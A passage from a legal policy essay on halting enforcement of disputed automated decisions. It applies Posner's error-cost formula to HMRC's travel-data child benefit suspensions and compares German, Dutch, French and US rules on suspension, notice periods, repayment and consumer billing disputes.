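The *Mathews* factors tell a court what to weigh but not how much each thing weighs. Judge Richard Posner proposed a way to do that in *American Hospital Supply* (1986), a federal appeal about a broken distribution contract. A court that considers a preliminary injunction has to act before it knows who is right, which is also the position of an agency with a disputed flag. Posner compared the harm of each possible mistake, multiplied by the chance of making it. Applied to a halt, his formula becomes:

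wait if *p* × *Hw* > (1 − *p*) × *Hd*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *Hw* is the harm of enforcing a wrong decision, and *Hd* is the harm of delaying a right one. The left side is the expected harm of enforcing at once, and the right side is the expected harm of waiting. Dividing both sides by *p* × *Hd* makes the rule easier to use. Enforcement should wait if *Hw* / *Hd* is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*.

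At *p* = 5%, that threshold is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so waiting is justified only if a wrong enforcement does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a right one. If the only harm from delay is lost money and the agency later recovers 70% of its overpayments, *Hd* is 30% of the sum delayed. *Hw* must then exceed 19 × 0.3, or 5.7, times that sum.

| Chance that the decision is wrong | *Hw* must exceed this multiple of *Hd* | With 70% recovery, this multiple of the sum delayed |
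|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.2 |

For a month of the mother's benefit, the 5% row gives 5,700 euros if the agency recovers none of its overpayments and 1,710 euros if it recovers 70%. An overdraft costs a family far less than either amount, but *Hw* is an average over all the families whose benefit the agency wrongly stops. If one in ten of them suffers a loss worth 20,000 euros, such as eviction, the average is at least 2,000 euros. Waiting is then worthwhile with 70% recovery, but not with none.

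*p* must be calculated for the people the halt covers. In the earlier example, the agency stopped 10,000 benefits, 1,000 families objected and 600 succeeded. If those 600 decisions were the only wrong ones, *p* is 6% for a halt that covers everybody and 60% for a halt on challenge. The threshold falls from nearly 16 to 0.67, which makes a halt on challenge much easier to justify. But if some of the 9,000 families who did not object had also stayed in the country, 6% is too low, and a halt on challenge does not help them.

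Judge Swygert, who dissented in Posner's case, objected to putting a mathematical formula into this area of law. Nobody can measure the harm of an eviction exactly, but the formula is still useful with rough guesses, because one can see how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer.

### Child benefit and the airline records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, enforced its decisions without waiting when it used travel data to find child benefit claimants who had emigrated. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (June 2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

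HMRC had good reason to check whether families were still eligible for child benefit. The benefit costs £13.3 billion a year and goes to about 6.9 million families, most of which do not have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child turns 16. A family could emigrate with a newborn and keep collecting the benefit for years. HMRC estimated that overpayments from fraud and error totalled £270 million in 2024–25, mostly because people had not reported a change in their circumstances.

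Between March and December 2024, HMRC ran a pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared their names with airline records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the records showed only who intended to fly, so a cancelled trip looked like a departure. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff therefore searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 cases investigated. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

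HMRC found 2,245 of them ineligible, or 61%, and took this as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately. That rate is a good reason to open enquiries, and it beat the 50% that HMRC achieved in its other child benefit checks, but it also means that 39% of the suspensions were wrong. Immediate suspension is then the better choice only if a wrong suspension does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as delaying a correct one. HMRC's equality assessment before the wider rollout described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden", which doesn't account for the stopped payments.

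The first full rollout began in August 2025 without the payroll check at the start. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that the purpose was to streamline the process, but the auditors found that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check too difficult for their temporary replacements. Operational and policy staff decided at a workshop to move the check to the end of the enquiry, without formally assessing the risk. HMRC also did not notice until later that the Home Office data now covered five years of travel instead of one. Some families came under suspicion because of an absence before their child was born. People who had flown to a European country received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

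By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payments to all of the families involved. As calls rose, it realised around mid-October that something was wrong, but it opened almost 10,000 more enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October. More than 14,000 of the suspensions date from 6 October or later. If HMRC had given a month's notice, none of those families would have lost a payment before it stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. This strongly supports the argument about batches, since the delay would have protected even families who never opened the letter.

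Northern Ireland shows why a trial run may not be enough. People there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, where nobody records their return. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a senior HMRC official, Jonathan Athow, estimated that the pilot had covered only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. The rollout covered 826, and 744 of those families turned out to be eligible, an error rate of 90%. At that rate, waiting would have been right even if a wrong suspension did only an eighth as much harm as delaying a correct one.

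HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, apologised and gave them four more weeks to reply. By April 2026, the National Audit Office found, the 23,794 cases had ended as follows:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
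| Removed after the payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

Eligible families and those removed by the check together make up 59%. HMRC estimated its gross savings from the rollout at £60 million, about half of the £128 million it had expected for the year.

Public criticism focused on the missing payroll check. In BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called dropping it a "costly error". But the check cannot find self-employed parents, and it would not have solved the problem by itself. Even if HMRC had removed those 5,327 families before suspending anyone, about half of the remaining suspensions with a known outcome would still have been wrong.

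A rule limited to automated decisions might not have helped either. HMRC told the auditors that staff had manually suspended the payments and decided who was eligible. A drafter who wants to cover such cases should make the halt depend on the automated flag, whether or not an employee acts on it.

### Why Parliament and the press had different figures

The reported error rate changed every few weeks for several months. In November 2025 HMRC told MPs that it had confirmed 3,673 families as eligible, or 15%. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that the count was 17,048, or 71%, and that 1,109 families, just under 5%, had been found non-compliant. GB News used the 71% figure in its headline, *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*. By March the count of eligible families had fallen to 13,700.

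Much of the confusion came from timing. HMRC could quickly clear people who telephoned or had a job, but it waited for those who didn't respond to miss their deadlines before declaring them ineligible. The 5% was therefore never an estimate of how many families had left. In January, 5,600 enquiries were still open, and Marks warned the committee that the ineligible share would probably settle between 30% and 50%.

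There was also a counting mistake. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter in which HMRC admitted that its earlier totals had included cases it had assessed but never opened. In September, Marks (2026) sent the committee a corrected series by month:

| Position in | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Open, corrected |
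|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 | 9,500 | 100 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The auditors' count of 9,010 ineligible cases in April is compatible with HMRC's 9,500. The auditors counted 507 families as open cases because they had asked HMRC to reconsider, while HMRC apparently left them among the ineligible. A National Audit Office press notice is more misleading. It says "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning, but this seems to leave out the 5,327 families whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too, so the better figure is about 14,000.

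Reported results for the pilot also differ. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) reports that HMRC found non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries, compared with the auditors' 61%. Successful appeals are a likely explanation. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, and adding those cases back to the auditors' figure raises it to about 71%. HMRC's estimate of the pilot's savings was £17 million in the letter and £15 million in the audit.

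The most recent figures for the first rollout are 39% ineligible and roughly 60% eligible, but neither is exact. Some people who had left may have passed the check by telephone, since HMRC did not ask them for documents. The ineligible group may also include eligible families who missed the letter or gave up, because HMRC treated silence as evidence of having moved.

### What a month's wait would have cost

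The published totals of £13.3 billion and 6.9 million families work out to about £1,930 per family a year, or £161 a month. By this rough, unofficial estimate, paying about 9,000 ineligible families for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the £60 million that HMRC expected to save.

The estimate assumes that the flagged families received the average amount, that HMRC would have recovered none of the extra payments, that the wait would have lasted one month, and that the notice would not have changed anyone's behaviour. At the 2026–27 rates, the cost would be about £1.1 million if every family had one child and £1.8 million if every family had two. Recovering any of the payments would reduce the cost. Slow processing is the larger risk, but even a three-month wait would have cost only about £4.4 million.

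A month's notice costs little because it gives up only one month of payments on each ineligible claim, and most of the saving comes from ending the claim. HMRC assumed 9,500 such claims, so a saving of £60 million is about £6,300 per claim, more than three years of average payments.

On the other side, some 14,000 eligible families together went without about £2.3 million for each month of suspension. HMRC backdated their payments, so the harm came from the delay, the paperwork and whatever the families could not pay for in the meantime. Under the formula, waiting a month would have been worthwhile if the average wrong suspension did more than about £102 of harm, or £31 if HMRC could recover 70% of the overpayments.

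Families went weeks without the benefit, and many faced a form with more than 70 questions, so an average harm above £102 seems likely, though nobody has measured it. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their money, but it had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some waited for months. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. Families had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so these payments are weak evidence of the harm to the other 14,000.

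### A month's notice with the same burden of proof

HMRC started again in March 2026. It now asks for evidence first and gives the family a month to reply. If nobody answers, it suspends the payments and allows another month before deciding whether to end the claim. It also restored the payroll check at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. At first it opened only 50 cases a week.

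By 27 July, according to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of them ineligible. That share could still change a lot, as it did in the first rollout. Marks also expects the measure to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. The month's notice can explain only a little of the shortfall. HMRC had planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, and an extra month's payment on each would cost about £12 million.

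The new process should also provide better evidence on whether people with weak cases use a halt to buy time, because a reply can now postpone the suspension. In the first rollout, many of the families HMRC found ineligible never replied, but their payments had already stopped, so replying with a hopeless case would have gained them nothing.

The claimant still has to prove her eligibility. HMRC now asks for two items of evidence instead of four: bank statements and travel documents showing the return journey. People who never took the flight can sign a declaration but must still provide evidence of residence. Under this process, the mother would keep her payments while she looked for the coach ticket, but she would lose the benefit if she could not find it and HMRC remained unconvinced.

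## Writing the halt for decisions by public bodies

HMRC set the one-month notice period itself, and managers short of staff could shorten it, just as they moved the payroll check in 2025. A halt written into statute would bind them. The statute's drafters must decide what triggers the halt, how long people have to object, which steps it freezes, when it ends, who may lift it early and what happens to money paid in the meantime.

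Legal systems differ on whether a challenge suspends a public body's decision by default. Under section 80(1) of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection suspends the decision, as does any lawsuit that follows it. Under Article 6:16 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, an objection does not suspend the decision unless a statute provides otherwise. In France, Article L4 of the Conseil d'État's *Code of Administrative Justice* (2014) likewise leaves a decision in force during a lawsuit unless the court orders a halt or a special statute provides one.

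The exceptions can matter more than the default. Germany excludes public charges from section 80(1), and under its tax code an objection does not normally halt a decision. Most German child benefit falls under the Income Tax Act, and so under the tax code, so the mother with the airline tickets would have to ask for a halt even in Germany.

| Rule | What triggers the halt | What it freezes | When it ends |
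|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 80 | An objection, usually within a month | The decision's effects, but not for public charges and some other cases | When no appeal remains, or some months after a defeat in the first court |
| Germany, tax code section 361 | A successful request | All or part of a tax demand | When the tax office or court specifies |
| Netherlands, Article 6:16 | A court order or a special statute | Whatever the order or statute covers | When the order or statute specifies |
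| France, minimum income | A complaint, a request to waive the debt, or an appeal | Recovery of past overpayments | When those proceedings end |
| US Medicaid | A hearing request before the cut takes effect | The end or reduction of services | At the hearing decision, ordinarily within 90 days |
| US tax "math errors" | The notice itself, for 60 days | Seizure of assets and collection through the courts | After 60 days, unless the taxpayer objects and so cancels the charge |

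### What triggers the halt

A halt can cover every adverse decision or only those that people challenge. Covering every decision delays the many that nobody disputes. A halt on challenge is easier to justify under the harm formula, but it does not help people who never bring a challenge.

A statute can halt a decision for a fixed period, then extend the halt if the person challenges it. Under § 6213 of the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code*, the IRS, the federal tax agency, must send a notice before it can charge most kinds of extra tax, then wait 90 days whether or not the taxpayer replies. If she petitions the Tax Court in that time, the wait continues until the court's decision is final.

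The Medicaid regulations, in the eCFR's *Title 42*, set a shorter wait, normally requiring the agency to give ten days' notice before it ends or reduces someone's services. If the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the services continue until the hearing decision. The wait that applies to everyone can be this short if it only has to give people time to open the letter and the agency time to notice a batch of bad decisions. The mother's agency could write on 1 March that her payments will stop on 1 April. If her objection arrived on 20 March, she would get April's 300 euros as usual.

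Without a notice period, people tend to discover the decision when a payment doesn't arrive, so most objections will come in just after that. A halt that covers every decision until an official looks at it instead produces a growing backlog of old flags that nobody has confirmed or dropped.

The law also has to define what counts as a challenge. IRS lawyers concluded that taxpayers need not put an objection to a math error charge in writing. Under Spanish tax law, however, De Bellis notes that a request for review must refer briefly to the facts and legal grounds. That discourages empty objections, but people cannot say what is wrong with a decision if the letter does not explain it. It is safer to let a phone call saying "I came home by coach" start the halt, and to ask for the ticket later.

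### How long people have to object

Ten days is very little time. For some late requests, the Medicaid regulations presume that a letter takes five days to arrive. If it does, a person who opens it at once has about five days left to act if she is to keep her services without a gap. In Germany people usually have a month to object, and in the Netherlands they have six weeks.

When a program looks for absent people, some of those it flags really are away when the letter arrives, even though they haven't moved, and they may need longer to respond. The American rule on ordinary tax notices gives people abroad 150 days instead of 90, but taxpayers have only 60 days to object to a math error, wherever they are. The *Purple Book* (2026) from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, recommends that Congress give those abroad longer.

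Lengthening the wait before a cut for everyone is expensive, because the agency keeps paying people who will never object. It is cheaper to keep the wait short and let a late objection restart the payments. Medicaid agencies may reinstate services if a recipient requests a hearing within ten days after the cut. They must do so if they gave no advance notice, the recipient asks within ten days of receiving notice of the cut, and the cut did not simply apply a law or policy. Until October 2034, they must also restart services that they stopped because mail to the recipient was returned, if they find the recipient before his or her eligibility ends.

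The deadline for objecting should not start if the decision letter is defective. Under section 58 of the German court code, people generally have a year to object if the decision lacks correct instructions on how to do so. Without a rule like this, an agency benefits from its own unclear letters. If officials reject a large share of objections as late, either the deadline is too short or the letters don't properly explain how and when to object.

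### Which steps the halt freezes

An agency that believes the mother has moved can stop her future payments, demand past ones back, add interest and charges, or deduct the debt from another benefit. A bar on "enforcement" may not clearly cover all of these.

French law on the minimum income, the *revenu de solidarité active*, protects people against one of them. Under Article L262-46 of the Social Action and Families Code, a complaint about the recovery of an overpayment suspends that recovery, as do a request to waive the debt and the appeals that follow. But the rule does not cover the continuing benefit. If it applied to the mother and the agency demanded 600 euros for two past months, she would not have to pay during the dispute, but she could still lose her 300 euros a month. The Medicaid rule focuses instead on keeping current services running.

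Extra charges also cause disputes. In a case that reached the Sächsisches OVG, Saxony's higher administrative court, a man objected to a sewerage bill of 8,257.50 marks in November 1995 and asked a court for a halt the following June. Two days later, the authority demanded another 542.25 marks in surcharges, reminder fees and enforcement costs. The court granted the halt in July, but the parties were still litigating over the extra charges in 2005.

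A drafter can prevent much of this by listing the steps the agency may not take: "From the date of the notice, the agency may not stop or reduce the payment, recover any sum, add interest or charges, or deduct the debt from other payments." The rule should also require the agency to undo steps it has already taken. Section 361 of the German tax code, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in *Abgabenordnung § 361 Aussetzung der Vollziehung*, provides for reversing enforcement when it is too late to suspend it.

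### Exceptions and halts on request

Section 80(2) of the German court code removes the automatic halt for public charges and costs, for urgent police measures and in cases set out in certain other statutes. Public bodies depend on a steady income, and without the exception for charges, anyone could postpone a tax by objecting to it. It is hard to tell, though, which bills count as public charges.

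The Sächsisches OVG held that one type of municipal claim for reimbursement was not a public charge, so an objection halted it. In a dispute over a fire brigade's costs, recorded by the state legal database Gesetze Bayern (2026), the applicant asked a court for a halt, and the municipality replied that her objection had already brought one about. Property tax, however, is a public charge. VG Bayreuth's *Beschluss v. 06.03.2026* (2026) rejected a request to halt a property tax bill as inadmissible because the applicant had not met the special conditions for going to court, which normally include asking the authority first.

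Few people who receive such a bill could work out which rule applies, so the letter should state whether an objection halts it. People also need a remedy if the agency gets this wrong. Justiz NRW's *Aussetzung der Vollziehung*, an official German guide, has a separate question about authorities that enforce a decision despite a halt or dispute that one exists. In the Saxon reimbursement case, the court declared that the halt existed.

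The tax code's halt on request avoids delay in hopeless cases. The tax office should grant it if there are serious doubts about the decision's legality, or if enforcement would cause undue hardship not required by an overriding public interest. People with good arguments can obtain a halt, as in Gesetze Bayern (2024), where a court suspended an income tax demand for 32,196 euros although the tax office opposed it. The court code has a similar hardship test for public charges. In a case from Gesetze Bayern (2021), it was unclear who would win on the merits, but the court halted the collection of fees from an applicant with legal aid because collection could have threatened his livelihood.

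The mother would struggle with both tests. She can hardly raise serious doubts about a data match before she knows what the system matched, and to prove hardship she would have to gather her bank statements while also looking for a coach ticket. An official would have to assess her case twice, once for the halt and once for the objection. German tax offices can also require collateral. Omnilex (2025) reproduces a case in which the office would suspend a tax demand only if the taxpayer offered something like securities, savings or a mortgage. Families on benefits rarely have any of these.

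Section 361 does keep an automatic halt for bans on running a business or practising a profession. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof) read this narrowly in *Keine vollziehungshemmende Wirkung eines Einspruchs gegen den Widerruf einer Versorgererlaubnis* (2013). It held that revoking an electricity supplier's tax licence did not ban the business, directly or indirectly, so the objection did not halt the revocation. A drafter who wants to protect livelihoods should name the decisions that qualify, such as the loss of a taxi licence.

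To have a decision suspended, Dutch objectors usually have to ask a court for interim relief and show that the matter is urgent. The childcare benefits scandal exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back tens of thousands of euros, and an objection did not by itself stop the collection. In 2023 the government consulted on a draft bill to strengthen the protective function of the General Administrative Law Act, with more attention to proportionality and to correcting mistakes. Such changes would make it easier to win an objection, but parents also need collection to stop while their objection is decided. Parliament could keep the general rule that an objection does not suspend a decision, because Article 6:16 already allows other statutes to make exceptions, and an automatic halt on recovering benefits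 would be an obvious one.

One way to test a halt on request is to look at the people who eventually win their objections. If few of them asked for a halt, or most asked but did not get one, the halt is not reaching the people it should protect.

### When the halt ends and who may lift it early

If a halt ends on a fixed date, the agency can wait for it to expire. The sum at risk keeps growing if the halt lasts until the agency decides and the agency has no deadline. Under Medicaid, the halt lasts until the hearing decision, which the agency must ordinarily reach within 90 days. The agency may take longer if the person asks for a delay or in an emergency, but it must record why. If an official has to confirm the machine's result, the statute can also make the decision lapse if nobody confirms it in time.

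Over 90 days, the mother would receive about 900 euros in continued payments. If the halt also covered a two-year lawsuit, the total would be about 8,100 euros. A disputed debt does not grow like this, so the agency loses little by waiting for a court as long as the person can still pay at the end. That is a good reason to let a halt on recovery last longer than a halt on stopping a regular payment, as the French rule does by covering appeals.

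Some halts end because the person fails to ask again. Under Oregon's *OAR 410-141-3910*, which governs Medicaid care through private health plans, a patient can keep her services while the plan considers her appeal. If she loses, she has ten days to request both a hearing and continued benefits. Requiring a second request stops services for people who accept the plan's answer, but also for those who thought their first request was enough. It would be simpler to treat the hearing request as a request to continue the services.

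Some decisions cannot wait even that long. German authorities may order immediate enforcement in the public interest or in the overriding interest of another party. Section 80(3) of the court code normally requires them to explain in writing why the particular decision is urgent, and a court can restore the halt. This is a useful model for automated decisions, provided that an official makes the order, not the system that produced the flag. If every letter contains the same paragraph about protecting public funds, immediate enforcement has become the default.

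Medicaid lets an agency give five days' notice instead of ten if it has facts that point to probable fraud, verified through other sources if possible. The person can still keep her services by requesting a hearing in time. An agency with only an airline match would have trouble meeting the condition for shorter notice, and even if it did, the mother would lose only five days of notice.

A different Medicaid exception would work badly for automated decisions. It lets the agency end services before the hearing decision if the hearing establishes that the only dispute is about law or policy. When a legislature abolishes dental cover, for instance, there may be no individual facts to examine, and thousands of hearing requests should not keep the old rule in force. But a programmer can also misstate the law, as happened in the case of Colorado's cancer patients. A challenge to that error could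 be called a pure dispute about law, and the patients might then lose the halt because of a mistake that affected all of them. The exception should apply only to changes that the legislature or the responsible authority actually made, not to claims that the program applies the wrong rule.

### What happens to money paid during the halt

If the person wins, she keeps the money she received because she was entitled to it. If the agency stopped paying at any point, it owes her the payments she missed. Medicaid agencies must backdate these payments to the day of the wrong decision, even if they concede before the hearing.

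If she loses, the legislature can let her keep the money or let the agency reclaim it. If she can keep it, nobody has to fear a debt for objecting, but people who know they have no case can gain by objecting. Under the Medicaid regulation, the state may recover the cost of the continued services from a person who loses but does not have to, as the National Health Law Program's *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal* explains. The state can also claim federal funding for part of that cost under the eCFR's *§ 431.250 Federal financial participation*.

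German taxpayers also owe interest on suspended tax that turns out to be due, at half a per cent a month under section 237 of the tax code. A year's halt on the 32,196 euros in the earlier case would cost about 1,930 euros. PwC's *AdV bei verfassungsrechtlichen Zweifeln an der Höhe der Aussetzungszinsen* describes a taxpayer who withdrew a lawsuit over his 2002 income tax and received an interest bill in 2023. He asked for a halt on that bill too, and the Federal Fiscal Court partly granted it. Haufe's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Höhe des Zinssatzes bei AdV* reports that the same court asked the Constitutional Court in May 2024 to rule on the rate.

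Charging interest makes sense for a company that could otherwise use a halt as a cheap loan, but much less sense for a family that spent the money on food. For benefits, a drafter could let people repay in small instalments without interest, and allow full recovery at once only from those who lied. The agency should also bear the cost of its own delay. If it had 90 days to decide the mother's case and took five months, she would repay at most 900 euros instead of 1,500.

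Where people can choose whether to keep receiving the benefit during a challenge, fear of repayment shows in how many decline it. If many of those who later win had declined the payments, the repayment rule is deterring people who were entitled to the benefit.

### How the American math error rule works

Of these rules, the math error procedure comes closest to a halt designed for automated decisions. The IRS uses it to correct tax returns millions of times a year without the notice and 90-day wait normally required.

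Suppose the IRS's computer checks a tax return against government records, finds that the taxpayer has already received a credit, and adds $1,400 to her bill. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The IRS sends a notice on 1 March 2027. It may record the debt at once, but for 60 days it may not seize her assets or sue her for it.
2. She has until 30 April to object. If she telephones on 20 March, the IRS must cancel the charge. It does not weigh her evidence first, and she does not have to show hardship.
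3. If the IRS still thinks she owes the money, it has to begin the ordinary procedure. A new notice on 1 June would give her until 30 August to petition the Tax Court.
4. If she petitions, the IRS may not collect until the court's decision is final.

The second step is valuable because it makes cancellation compulsory. An objection removes the automated decision, and the agency has to judge whether the case is worth pursuing by the slower route. A normal halt only postpones the decision's effects, so the agency can later enforce it without looking at it again. In the mother's case, her call about the coach would oblige the agency to withdraw the finding that she had emigrated and open an ordinary enquiry if it still had doubts. But a family that had really left could make the same call, and the agency would have to keep paying while it investigated.

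If the taxpayer does not respond within 60 days, the charge becomes final and she generally loses the chance to go to the Tax Court. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025), her usual remedy is then to pay, claim a refund and, if the IRS refuses, sue for it in another federal court. Taxpayers therefore depend on a clear notice, but many notices were poor. Some listed several possible errors without identifying the one that applied. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) reports that more than five million notices omitted the 60-day period altogether.

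The U.S. Congress responded with *Public Law 119–39* (2025), which applies to notices sent after 25 November 2026. The IRS must describe the error in plain language, identify the line of the return and itemise how the correction changes the result. A list of possible errors is no longer enough. The last day to object must appear in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address on the first page. If the IRS cancels the charge, it must send an equally specific notice of the cancellation.

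The law also gave the IRS until late May 2026 to let people object in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person. By May 2027 the IRS must start a trial of certified or registered post and report to Congress on how it affects responses and cancellations. That should produce rare evidence on how many people lose their rights because a letter never arrives. The act does not specify what happens if a notice breaks the new rules. A drafter who copies it should add that the 60 days begin only when the agency sends a correct notice.

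The stay during those 60 days is also incomplete, because it lists seizures and court proceedings but does not mention deducting the debt from a later refund.

The procedure suits simple errors best. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Continue to Limit the IRS's Use of "Math Error Authority"* (2024) counts 22 categories of error and urges Congress to limit them to clear-cut cases, although the Treasury has repeatedly asked for more power. A mistake in addition is clear from the return itself. Another category covers a parent who claims a tax credit for a child when a federal child support register lists that parent as living apart from the child. This error is less clear because the register may be out of date, just as an airline record may omit a traveller's journey home. People have a greater need for an easy way to cancel a decision when the agency can easily issue it without checking.

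### When there is nothing to freeze

A halt preserves the position a person was in before the decision. If the mother applies for a benefit for a newborn and the program refuses, suspending the refusal would not get her any money, because she was not receiving the benefit before the decision.

German tax procedure therefore has a separate remedy, the interim order. Haufe's *Zweck der Vorschrift* explains that suspending a decision temporarily frees a person from an obligation, while an interim order can require the authority to do something and so provisionally improve the person's position. Courts grant these orders only under narrow conditions, and applicants have to bring their own case for one, which most people refused a few hundred euros will not do.

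A statute can instead set a fast deadline for a human decision. Medicaid offers expedited hearings to people whose health could suffer from the ordinary wait, and agencies must decide expedited eligibility claims within seven working days. A deadline costs little in wrong payments, but it helps applicants only if missing it has consequences. Otherwise an overworked agency will let it pass.

The alternative is a provisional grant, in which the agency pays while it checks. Section 41a of Book II of Germany's Social Code requires a provisional decision on basic income support if establishing the facts will take some time and the applicant probably qualifies. In the United States, applicants for disability payments under Supplemental Security Income, a programme for people with little money, can receive up to six months of payments before the formal finding if they seem sufficiently likely to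 be disabled. They do not have to repay the money just because the agency later finds that they are not disabled.

Provisional grants carry more risk than halts because an agency has usually checked an existing recipient at least once, but nobody has checked a new applicant. A right to immediate payment would also attract people who have no claim. It is therefore fair to require some evidence, such as a birth certificate and proof of address for the mother's newborn. A drafter could combine the two remedies by giving an official 30 days to review a disputed refusal and requiring provisional payments from the 31st day to anyone who has supplied those documents. Most applicants would then get a quick answer, and the agency could avoid that risk by meeting its deadline.

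Sometimes the agency makes no decision, so there is nothing to challenge. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes how the IRS diverts some tax returns from normal processing and holds the refunds, while taxpayers see only generic updates and may not know whether they need to act. The statute should treat a failure to decide within a set time as a refusal, and the same deadline for review should then start.

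Even after a refusal, the applicant's time limit for challenging it is worth pausing. When the IRS rejects a refund claim, the taxpayer generally has two years to sue, and asking the IRS to reconsider does not pause that limit. In the 2025 financial year, an internal appeal took 337 days on average, almost half of that time. After two years, the law bars the IRS from paying even a valid claim, unless both sides agreed to an extension beforehand. Pausing the time limit during internal review would place very little burden on the agency.

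Finally, the statute has to define what counts as a first-time refusal. Many benefits run for six or twelve months and then need renewing. SNAP, the American food assistance programme, continues benefits during an appeal only while the current period of approval lasts. A legislature that copied this rule could unintentionally weaken its halt, because an agency could approve benefits for three months at a time, let them expire, and call every adverse decision a refusal to renew. The statute should treat a refusal to renew as the end of an existing benefit if the person applied to renew on time.

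## Writing the halt for decisions by companies

A benefits agency cannot choose whom it serves. It has to take the mother back if she wins, and taxpayers cover whatever it overpaid in the meantime. A company, by contrast, writes the terms of its contracts with customers and workers. It can raise prices to recover its losses or turn away the people it expects to cause them.

### How a contract changes the halt

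Suppose a bank has 100,000 card customers, and 1,000 of them dispute a $600 charge each year. If a halt lets 5% of those 1,000 succeed with false claims, the bank loses $30,000, or 30 cents per customer, which it can easily add to its fees. But it may instead try to guess from credit files who the fifty cheats will be and refuse everyone who resembles them, most of whom would be honest.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars a lender from discriminating against an applicant because she has in good faith used her rights under the federal consumer credit statutes. A drafter should copy that ban, but it covers only retaliation against people who have already complained. A company could still tighten its screening for everybody, so a regulator should compare refusal rates before and after a halt takes effect.

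The harm a halt can do also depends on what the company must do during it. A lender that has to wait three months for $600 loses very little, but a ride-hailing company that has to keep sending passengers to a driver accused of assault puts other people at risk. Consumer law has gone furthest in requiring halts for disputed sums of money, while lawmakers have been more cautious about making a company keep an account open.

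### One disputed charge under four American statutes

Between 1970 and 1978, the US Congress passed four consumer statutes that combine a pause with a duty to justify, in very different proportions. Suppose a woman in Ohio receives a credit card statement dated 1 March that includes $600 for a sofa that never arrived.

Under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, her written complaint must reach the card issuer within 60 days of the statement, so by 30 April. If it arrives on 20 March, the issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days, so by 18 June at the latest. Until the issuer resolves the complaint, she need not pay the $600 or the interest on it. The issuer may not try to collect the money, report her as delinquent for withholding it, or close her account because she complained in good faith. It may count the $600 against her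 credit limit, a sensible compromise because it stops her from borrowing the same money twice.

When a customer says that goods never came, the issuer must also determine that the seller delivered or sent them before it can treat the charge as correct. Here it would need a delivery record from the furniture shop. If the customer denies making the purchase at all and the issuer sues her, the issuer must prove that she authorised it. An issuer that breaks the complaint procedure forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the charge was right. That penalty was modest in 1974, and Congress has not raised it since.

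Card issuers can accept this halt partly because they often don't bear the loss. Under the card networks' rules, the issuer can reverse the payment and leave the shop to show that it delivered the sofa. A drafter should find out who will pay for a halt, since a small shop may be less able to afford it than the bank.

Computer errors were a familiar grievance before the 1974 act, but it is harder to establish whether they prompted it. In *Ford Motor Credit v. Swarens* (1969), a Kentucky court upheld damages for a man whose car the lender had repossessed, although he was up to date with his payments and had shown its agents his cancelled cheques. The lender blamed its computer, but the court thought that trusting a computer to be infallible was hardly a defence. The act's stated purpose, to protect consumers from inaccurate and unfair billing, does not mention computers, and its definition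 of a billing error covers mistakes in arithmetic or in recording payments whoever makes them. The woman therefore does not have to find out whether software was involved before she complains.

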